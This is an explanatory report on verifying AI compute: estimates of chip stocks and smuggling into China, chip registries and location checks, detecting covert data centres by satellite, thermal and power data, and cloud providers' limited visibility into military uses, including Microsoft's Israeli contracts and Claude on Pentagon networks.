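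Epoch AI judges that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, but it does not attempt a full breakdown of the rest. It could estimate OpenAI's share fairly well because OpenAI had published the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which a secret military customer would not do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without rules that make cloud providers check who their customers are.

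### Smuggled chips

The chip balance can be calculated for a single company, such as the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed. Press investigators found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That left about 50,000 unaccounted for. Those chips may or may not have reached China, but comparing the two figures identified a gap to investigate.

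Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is about 3% of the world's compute but roughly a third of China's. At the upper end, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. The estimate combines two methods:

- The first starts from reported cases of diverted or missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts these for false allegations and failed deliveries, then scales them up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling. This gives about 530,000.
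- The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, and allows for sales that bypass dealers. This gives about 700,000.

The estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate, which is very uncertain. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The analyst Aqib Zakaria had earlier estimated 452,000, but he built on a study by the Center for a New American Security that Epoch AI also used for its second method.

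Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Smugglers who mislabel goods at one border may not do so at the next, so comparing the two countries' records can reveal shipments that neither set would reveal alone.

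Much of the other evidence comes from prosecutions. In November 2025 the US Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals accused of moving chips through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In the largest case that Epoch AI examined, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. They say explicitly that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025.

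Investigators often uncover such schemes after the chips are gone. One arrest can expose a long series of earlier shipments, which helps account for missing chips but gives little advance warning. US officials held shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public, so governments may know much more than published estimates suggest.

Smuggled chips may go to civilian or military users. Reported buyers include an electrical appliance company, and selling these chips is legal inside China. But once chips have entered China unrecorded, foreign analysts cannot easily tell which went to civilian users and which to the military.

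### Chips made in China

Outsiders count Chinese-made AI chips less accurately than Nvidia's. Huawei is the main producer, and Epoch AI has no chip revenue figures for it like those Nvidia publishes. Epoch AI cautions against taking its ranges for Huawei too literally. Its central estimate for the Ascend 910C in the first quarter of 2024 is 12,500 chips, with a range of 6,250 to 25,000.

Even the origin of Huawei's chips is uncertain. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. If so, TSMC's production records would have included the chips but listed the front companies as the customers. Accurate production counts are therefore of little use for tracing ownership unless the manufacturer also knows who the real buyers are.

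Epoch AI judges that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output more than anything else. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made memory, that figure could stay around 1% through 2028. An analyst who can estimate China's HBM supply can therefore estimate the maximum number of AI chips it can make without seeing inside Huawei's factories. That maximum will rise as Chinese memory makers expand towards 2030.

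For now the amounts are small by American standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's compute through legal purchases and domestic production. Smuggled chips add about 3%, which brings the total close to the 10% in the customs analysis.

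American export controls keep chips out of China, which lowers the limit on how large any programme there could be. They also make the chips China does acquire harder to count, because fewer come from legal Nvidia sales, which appear in company accounts, and more are smuggled or made in China. By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to ship there.

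### Why track chips instead of searching for sites

Despite these gaps, Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips than search for secret data centres, and they give three reasons.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that searchers could reliably find the sites that matter. They think a state that had the chips could probably hide one of the 5,000-chip clusters that distributed training might use, which would each draw only about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes. A million H100-equivalents would fill 200 such clusters.

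Chips are also closer than data centres to what an AI agreement would regulate. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that more than 80% of data centre power went to work other than AI. Inspectors who checked every data centre would waste most of their visits, and would ask to enter buildings that run classified government networks.

Their remaining reason is that the supply chain is narrow. A monitor could record each chip at one of a few factories and track it from there, which is easier than finding it again among thousands of buildings. They also recommend watching data centre construction.

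The argument is strongest for chips not yet made. If monitors had begun recording every new chip at the start of 2026, the growth rates above suggest that their records would cover about 60% of the world's compute by the end of the year. The other 20 million H100-equivalents would be unrecorded, and these older chips can do more each year as AI tasks need less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that if monitors controlled all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began.

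### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and approved location, and update the entry whenever the chip changed hands. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, seven of which include a registry. Only two include measures to detect illegal chip trading, although smuggling is the best-documented way for chips to disappear from the records.

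Someone also has to check that the chips are where the registry lists them. Inspectors can visit, or a trusted server can contact the chips over the internet. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the second method, known as ping-based verification. A server at a known location sends a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the two. A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds, for example, must have come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but it cannot show which building the chip is in or what it is being used for.

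A chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key. Someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract the key and use it to answer location checks from a different place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel try to remove this weakness by identifying each processor from small physical differences in its hardware. Their method recognised up to 100% of processors correctly, but only in small tests.

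*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 review of the options by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends ping-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It also recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times it changes hands. The researchers expect such a system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a significant but feasible price. They also think its supporters have given too little attention to its shortcomings.

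The United States is close to requiring something of this kind. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Act was not yet law. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to check whether exported AI chips had gone to forbidden destinations. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States or chips that China makes.

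The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits.

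Secret military work is the hardest case for these checks, because a military may run it on computers with no connection to the internet. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that it allows for such sites by accepting periodic audits in place of pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic audits need not be random, and that an operator who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive. A chip that does not reply to a ping may be broken, disconnected or somewhere it should not be, and a regulator cannot tell which unless someone enters the building to check.

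## Finding undeclared data centres by satellite, heat and power use

Before inspectors can check the chips at a site that a state has not declared, other states have to find it from its construction, waste heat or electricity demand. Researchers without secret intelligence already find civilian data centres this way, and they have improved quickly. Epoch AI's catalogue covered only about 15% of delivered AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage of deployed compute at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Estimates based on total chip production put coverage lower, at a quarter to a third, probably because many of the chips sold are not yet running.

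Most of those sites belong to companies that made little effort to hide them. A covert site would be harder to find, and some steps of the method would fail altogether.

### From cleared ground to an estimate of compute

Epoch AI usually gets a data centre's rough location from company announcements, local news, social media posts and commercial databases, then looks for the site in satellite images. It found some of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi this way. Press reports led the team to Madison County, where images showed a large area of freshly cleared land and some likely buildings. The buildings matched an Amazon data centre that the team had already identified in Indiana. The team also came across nearby Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

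From above, data centres and warehouses both look like big boxes with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI identifies data centres by a combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup diesel generators along the building and an electrical substation nearby. Warehouses have lorries and loading areas around their edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. These clues vary by country. Chinese operators, for example, often put the substation inside a building.

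In the United States, permits provide much of the information missing from images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup generators to run the whole site, so their total capacity is a useful first estimate of how much power the site needs. This estimate is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have too little backup to run everything. Many places do not publish permits, and a state that wanted to keep a data centre secret would be unlikely to publish one for it.

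Images taken over months or years show when construction began and how fast it is progressing. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-metre pixels, enough to date land clearing and roofing. Epoch AI has used satellite images to time construction at a large campus of the Chinese company VNET. Five buildings each took roughly a year from clearing to operation, and four more are on course for about two years. An observer who knew from the start that these were data centres would have a year or two of notice. But in FAS's list of construction stages, the cooling equipment and substations come near the end, after the roof and cladding. Without another reason for suspicion, an analyst might not recognise the building as a data centre until shortly before it began operating.

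Cooling equipment also provides an estimate of power, because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how capacity depends on the type of unit, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates the power available to the computers, or IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

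The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. On one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow equivalent to about 212 MW.

Few checks turn out this well. Estimates based on the product specifications could be up to a factor of two too high or too low. Epoch AI's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, but it had tuned its model partly on those figures. The team once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside,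 so the most useful clue can be missing even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

Converting power into compute is the weakest step in estimating a covert site's capacity, because the result depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI usually infers the type from the owner's known purchases and the date the site opened. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a Chinese data centre with 169 MW of IT power but only about 32,000 H100-equivalents, because it appears to use Nvidia's export-limited H20 chips. The site in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* has 237 MW and about 199,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times as much compute per megawatt. If analysts found a 169 MW site and didn't know who owned it, they would have to allow for anything from about 32,000 H100-equivalents to almost 200,000, the amount it would hold if its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2.

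### Ajman and Memphis

FAS's two case studies show that satellite and aerial images can reveal when a company's activities don't match its statements or permits. In October 2024 Khazna, a large Middle Eastern data centre builder, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 3 April showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the schedule had also slipped. The April announcement gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase.

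In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre. Photographs from a commissioned flight showed that there were 35 by April 2025. After public complaints the company began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. FAS also compared a new substation at the site with an older one of similar size and inferred that it could supply about 150 MW, which agreed with the local utility's plans.

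The analysts already knew where both sites were and had a claim to test. Without that knowledge, Ajman would have been hard to identify early on. In May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement, it consisted of two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, and nothing about it suggested a data centre. FAS concludes that satellite images work much better for following construction at known sites than for finding unknown ones, and that even very large data centres may look too ordinary to find unless analysts already know where they are.

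Covert sites are not publicly announced, which seriously limits detection by satellite. The first lead would probably have to come from an informant, a missing chip shipment or a supplier. Baker and colleagues note that data centres need many specialised components besides AI chips, so the records of the firms that sell them could point to a hidden site. They expect satellite images to be most useful when inspectors can visit suspicious sites.

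### Detection and the size of the site

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic than FAS about large sites. They think satellites can reliably detect a data centre above 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is hiding it. Their reason is again cooling. A data centre of that size fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, and a row of cooling towers is unusual beside such a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

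Smaller data centres need less conspicuous equipment:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found | Detection without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings | Mostly feasible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | No distinctive exterior |

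Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out that a state is hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that frontier-scale data centres cannot be hidden because they are too big and use too much power. These views are compatible if "frontier-scale" refers to today's largest sites, which have around a million H100-equivalents. But about 10,000 H100-equivalents are enough to train a 2024 frontier model in about a month.

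The 10 MW threshold comes from one small study. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published an image classifier that identifies data centres. It recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show reliably how often it would fail on small sites, since a classifier that recognised half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

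Classifying a building in a chosen image is also easier than finding it in a whole country. This may explain much of why Koopmanschap and Barten disagree with FAS, which regards automated searching as still largely conceptual. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a single study can show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not at what size it stops being possible. On the public evidence, an analyst looking at a 10 MW data centre would probably recognise it, but nobody has shown that a search would find it. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

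### Heat, electricity and underground sites

Infrared images can show whether a building's cooling equipment is running, whereas an ordinary satellite image can show only that the equipment is there. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run and need cooling constantly. In *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, describes a drone survey of a 50 MW building that was supposed to have started up in October 2025. The cooling units on the roof were cold, so the building was not yet operating.

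A foreign state could rarely fly a drone over a suspected military site, but it could use a satellite. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a British thermal-imaging company, released a satellite image with a resolution of 3.5 metres of a large computing site in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. The site is a bitcoin mine that uses 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. An analyst with only the thermal image would know that a huge number of computers were running, but could easily mistake them for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think ordinary images are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

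Electricity records might reveal a data centre that looks like an ordinary building. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays high and nearly constant. A utility would notice a new 10 MW load of this kind, but could mistake it for a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. The cryptocurrency mines identified in the United States alone have an estimated combined capacity of more than 10 GW. A 0.1 MW data centre would be one of millions of customers of similar size.

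Foreign analysts would also need the utility's cooperation, which a state with a secret programme is unlikely to allow. A site with its own power plant might not appear in the utility's records, although the plant could reveal the site in other ways, as xAI's turbines did in Memphis. Koopmanschap and Barten see power monitoring mainly as a supplement to images. It may flag an ordinary-looking building that uses a suspicious amount of electricity, while images may show suspicious equipment outside a site whose electricity use is unremarkable.

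Putting a data centre underground hides the building, but the state still has to excavate the space, supply power and get rid of the heat. Intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, including seismic sensors, and Scher and Thiergart suggest using these methods to find data centres. But the sensors have to be close to the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them a way to confirm a suspicion rather than search a country. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how small an underground site the sensors could detect.

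### Underwater data centres

Underwater sites are another possible hiding place. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider whether a state could carry out a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They find that a well-resourced state probably could, but at great cost and with long delays.

Existing underwater data centres use far less power than the 150 to 200 MW the hypothetical site would need. Microsoft's Natick module, which operated off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, used 240 kW, and a partly submerged Chinese site near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. Neither power supply nor cooling is the main obstacle to a larger site, because submarine cables can carry enough power and seawater removes heat well.

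Repairs are much harder in a sealed capsule on the seabed. Meta's training of a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Many faults need a technician to replace or reconnect something by hand, which is impossible inside the capsule. The operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep bringing capsules to the surface.

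Once an underwater data centre was running, outsiders would struggle to find it. Teague and colleagues calculate that in most open coastal waters its heat would change the surface temperature by less than the natural variation. Its transformers would hum, but a listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it. That is inside the suspected state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce sound at the same frequencies, so detecting a hum would not be enough to identify its source.

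Construction would be much easier to spot. The site would need heavy power cables and large pressure vessels, which few shipyards can make. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the kind needed. Satellites can track these ships and monitor the shipyards. Maintenance visits would provide more chances to detect the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

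### Training spread over several sites

A state could also divide one training run among several data centres, but this does little to hide them if they are large. Rahman cites a design that would connect 23 sites with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and use 10 GW in total. Each site would average more than 400 MW and be easy to see. Analysts might not realise that all 23 were working on the same model, so they could underestimate the largest model the state was able to train.

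Training spread across many small sites would be a more serious problem. Rahman models training on clusters too small to require registration under even the strictest proposed agreement, and concludes that heat and power monitoring would not detect them. Small clusters connected by ordinary internet links train less efficiently than one large data centre, and Rahman estimates that this would roughly triple the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, the size of a 2024 frontier run. For larger runs the cost rises steeply. These estimates depend on extrapolation, since the largest published run of this kind used about a twentieth of 10²⁵ FLOP.

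The inefficiency also means that a state would need more chips, and a chip registry would be more likely to reveal that they were missing. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, adds that technicians might report the operation. It expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and suggests that inspecting one site could lead to the rest. Rahman's paper, published a month later, implies that a training run at the 2024 frontier would need far fewer sites, which would also mean fewer potential informants. MIRI assumes an international agreement with a chip registry, protection for whistleblowers and the right to inspect suspicious sites. Without such an agreement, foreign intelligence agencies would have to find the informants themselves.

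### What the civilian building boom does to the search

The boom in civilian data centres has produced experience and tools that a government can use to look for covert sites. Analysts recognised Amazon's buildings in Mississippi because they had studied one in Indiana, and they could test their cooling model on civilian sites with published figures. The market for tools is also growing. SatVu promotes its thermal images as a way to follow the growth and energy use of large computing sites, and SynMax uses satellites and drones to check whether data centres are on schedule. Members of the public are learning the techniques too. In February 2026 the Center for Progressive Reform, an American environmental group, offered a free online training session called *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking*.

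Most experience with these methods comes from the United States, however. Epoch AI covers more sites there than anywhere else, including 14 in Texas. FAS says that data centres in other countries may look different and that analysts should study them. Such work would be especially valuable in China, where analysts cannot count on permits and company statements to supply missing information.

The boom also adds to the number of buildings that resemble a covert site. The often-cited estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW dates from 2023 and was presented even then as probably too low. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) identified 403 very large data centres operating in the United States alone between May 2024 and April 2025, with a median capacity of 36 MW. The list is incomplete,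 since these sites use an estimated 56% to 82% of the electricity consumed by such data centres in the country.

Companies and governments in China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024, according to Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). One industrial zone in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, has more than thirty data centres, with more under construction (The Standard, *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*), so an extra building there would hardly attract attention.

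The illustration below assumes the country has one covert site and reuses the invented error rates from the earlier example. These are a 90% chance of flagging a covert site and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a civilian one, unless the table gives another rate for civilian sites.

| Situation | Civilian sites wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the covert one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 similar civilian sites | 25 | 1 in 29 |
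| 2,000 similar sites after a building boom | 100 | 1 in 112 |
| 2,000 sites, but better analysts wrongly flag only 1% | 20 | 1 in 23 |
| 2,000 sites, of which analysts have already ruled out 1,600 | 20 | 1 in 23 |
| 2,000 sites, with a second, independent test of every flagged site | 5 | 1 in 7 |

When the number of similar sites quadruples, analysts have to cut their false-alarm rate by three-quarters to keep the number of false alarms the same. The practice they get from the boom might allow them to do this. They could also use a good public catalogue to rule out civilian sites as quickly as companies build them. The last row is based on the assumptions that the second test has the same error rates as the first and that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, so the chance of catching the covert site falls from 90% to 81%. In practice, the mistakes might be related. A bitcoin mine, for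 example, has large cooling units and a constant demand for power, so it could cause a false alarm in both tests.

A government could afford to look more closely at a hundred false alarms. FAS puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at between hundreds of dollars and several thousand, so imaging every flagged site would cost well under a million dollars. The images would be enough to rule out many of the factories and warehouses. Searching for sites as small as 1 MW would produce far more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that there could be up to 30,000 data centres of at least that size worldwide, and wrongly flagging 5% of them would produce 1,500 false alarms, not including hospitals and supermarkets.

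Closer images would help much less to distinguish a covert data centre from civilian ones, because the buildings can be identical. A company could also do secret work for the state at a catalogued site it owns without changing the outside of the building.

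## What cloud providers and regulators can see of military work

After analysts map a data centre and estimate how many chips it holds, they still need to find out who is using the chips and for what. Employees of the companies that run the data centre are the most likely to know.

A single computing job can involve several companies. One may own the building, another may own the chips, a third may sell time on them, and a fourth may have developed the model. Each learns something different about the customer, and perhaps none learns enough to recognise military work.

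### What a provider's records contain

A cloud provider needs some information simply to send out bills and keep its machines running.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name | Who signed the contract | Who wants the work done |
| Payments | How much the customer spent, and from which account | Where the money first came from |
| Chip type and hours | The most computation the customer could have done | Whether the chips trained a model, ran one or did something else |
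| Network traffic | How much data moved, when and where | What the data was, if the customer encrypted it |
| Power use | When the chips were busy | What they were calculating |

A cloud provider doesn't normally know what data a customer is using, what model the customer is building or why. It usually promises in its contracts not to look.

Chip-hours are the best guide to a job's scale. At the H100 speed used in the earlier estimates, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost the customer $14 million, and any provider would notice an order of that size. Using 10²³ FLOP to adapt an existing model takes about 70,000 chip-hours and would cost $140,000. A provider with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours to sell each year, so the smaller job would use less than 0.01% of them.

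Providers might learn more from records they already keep. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) outlines a method for recognising frontier training. A provider would list the chip configurations suited to such training, record how known jobs behave on each one and use those records to train an automatic classifier. It would then ask customers to declare what they were doing and check their answers against the classifier's results. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats the method's reliability as an open question, especially if a customer adds misleading activity or splits a job between accounts and providers. Seferis and Fist are more hopeful about detecting split jobs, which is only one of these problems.

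Even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify the scale of a workload better than its purpose. A model that finds lorries in aerial video needs much the same computation whether an army or a motorway agency will use it. The two cases differ in the data and the customer's plans, and the classifier is meant to work without reading the data.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see much more, because users send it their questions and files. Anthropic's safeguards on the public version of its model Claude, for example, can detect and stop harmful use as it happens. A military planning a secret operation therefore has reason to run the model somewhere the developer can't monitor it.

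### How a provider loses sight of its customer

A cloud provider can check a customer's registration documents and still not learn who is behind it if the customer is a shell company, a business that exists mainly on paper. Wasil and colleagues list shell companies as a way to evade financial monitoring, but they also describe a case from the early 2010s in which a bank's report of suspicious activity exposed an international bribery scheme. Investigators made several arrests and seized more than $100 million. American banks have a legal duty to report suspicious transactions, but a cloud provider might have no duty to report similar suspicions.

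Resale hides customers even when nobody uses a false name. A reseller buys computing time in bulk and sells it on, so the original provider sees only the reseller's account. The reseller knows the buyer but may have no access to the machines. An investigator would need records from both companies to connect a customer with a particular set of chips.

Confidential computing limits what the provider can see inside the machine. The computer keeps the customer's data encrypted in memory, and the processor decrypts it only in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. Before sending any data, the customer can request a signed statement from the processor of which software is running there, a check called attestation. The provider can still count chip-hours and measure power, but it may be unable to inspect the work even under a court order. Baker and colleagues propose using the same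 security features to confirm what a chip has been doing, which might eventually help treaty inspectors.

Militaries can also use a separate government cloud, whose servers are reserved for public bodies and often run by staff with security clearances. A sovereign cloud keeps the data and its operators under one country's control. The most isolated systems have no connection to the internet. The provider sometimes operates these systems and sometimes only delivers the software.

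Microsoft (2025) reviewed its work for Israel's Ministry of Defence and acknowledged that it could not see how the ministry used Microsoft software on the ministry's own servers. It also could not see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

Security clearances can also limit what a provider's head office knows. An engineer who holds a foreign clearance may know what a military customer is doing but have a legal duty not to tell head office. Microsoft promised in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* to re-examine how it manages clearances in some countries outside the United States.

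### Israeli intelligence on Microsoft's cloud

In November 2021 Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that the company then developed a separate area for the unit within Azure, its cloud platform. By early 2022 engineers from Microsoft and the unit were in daily contact. The unit stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls there, and three Israeli intelligence sources told reporters that it had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza.

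The public learned about the project on 6 August 2025, roughly three and a half years after the engineers started work. +972 Magazine, its Hebrew-language partner Local Call and the Guardian had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Internal Microsoft documents obtained by the Guardian suggested that the company held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units.

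Such a project is almost impossible to detect from outside. About 600 hard drives of 20 terabytes each could hold one copy of the data, and they would fit in a few racks. Satellite images and counts of AI chips would not have helped anyone find it.

In May 2025, after employees raised concerns, Microsoft announced the results of an internal review and additional work by an outside firm. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. They found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza.

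In August, the law firm Covington & Burling began a second review, this time of a more precise allegation. Within six weeks it had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The investigators used Microsoft's financial accounts, internal documents and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, as Microsoft's president told staff on 25 September (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). He added that some of the Guardian's sources had information the company could not access without breaking its privacy commitments.

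Microsoft probably also had many of the relevant business records during the first review. It may have missed their importance partly because local staff did not volunteer what they knew. The Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* raises the possibility that employees in Israel concealed information. Microsoft later investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters, and the subsidiary's head left in 2026, according to reports cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026).

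The people closest to the project could apparently work out its purpose from ordinary technical details. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Microsoft's local executives were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but knew that the unit had run out of space and that the files were audio. Microsoft denied knowing about surveillance of civilians and said its dealings with the unit concerned cybersecurity and were not secret.

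On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. The unit seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands before then, within days of the August article, and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Any outsider who wanted to keep watching the unit would have had to start again with a different provider.

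The delay of three and a half years comes from one project that sources eventually exposed. It can't be treated as an average for hidden projects, because nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. Microsoft's final summary didn't change the findings, so the company still hasn't established exactly what the unit stored or how it used the AI services.

### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

The Pentagon's use of Claude was much less secret. In late 2024 Anthropic made the model available on a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir and cleared for information up to "secret". Scientific American reports that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. A two-year agreement in 2025 was worth up to $200 million. Outsiders could therefore learn early that the programme existed and who supplied the model, but not which operations used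 it.

More details emerged because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic would not allow its use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. By 16 February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) had reported that officials were close to cutting ties with the company. On 24 February, Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the military had used Claude during the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

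That disclosure came less than eight weeks after the raid, but about 15 months after Claude entered classified systems. Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among Claude's military uses (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* later reported that Palantir used Claude in Maven Smart System, a digital control platform that the US military had deployed in its Iran campaign.

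Officials told Fox News that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir whether Claude was involved in the raid, and that Palantir had passed the question on to the Pentagon. Anthropic disputes this account. If the officials are right, Anthropic knew less than Palantir about how its own model was used, and asking damaged its relationship with the Pentagon.

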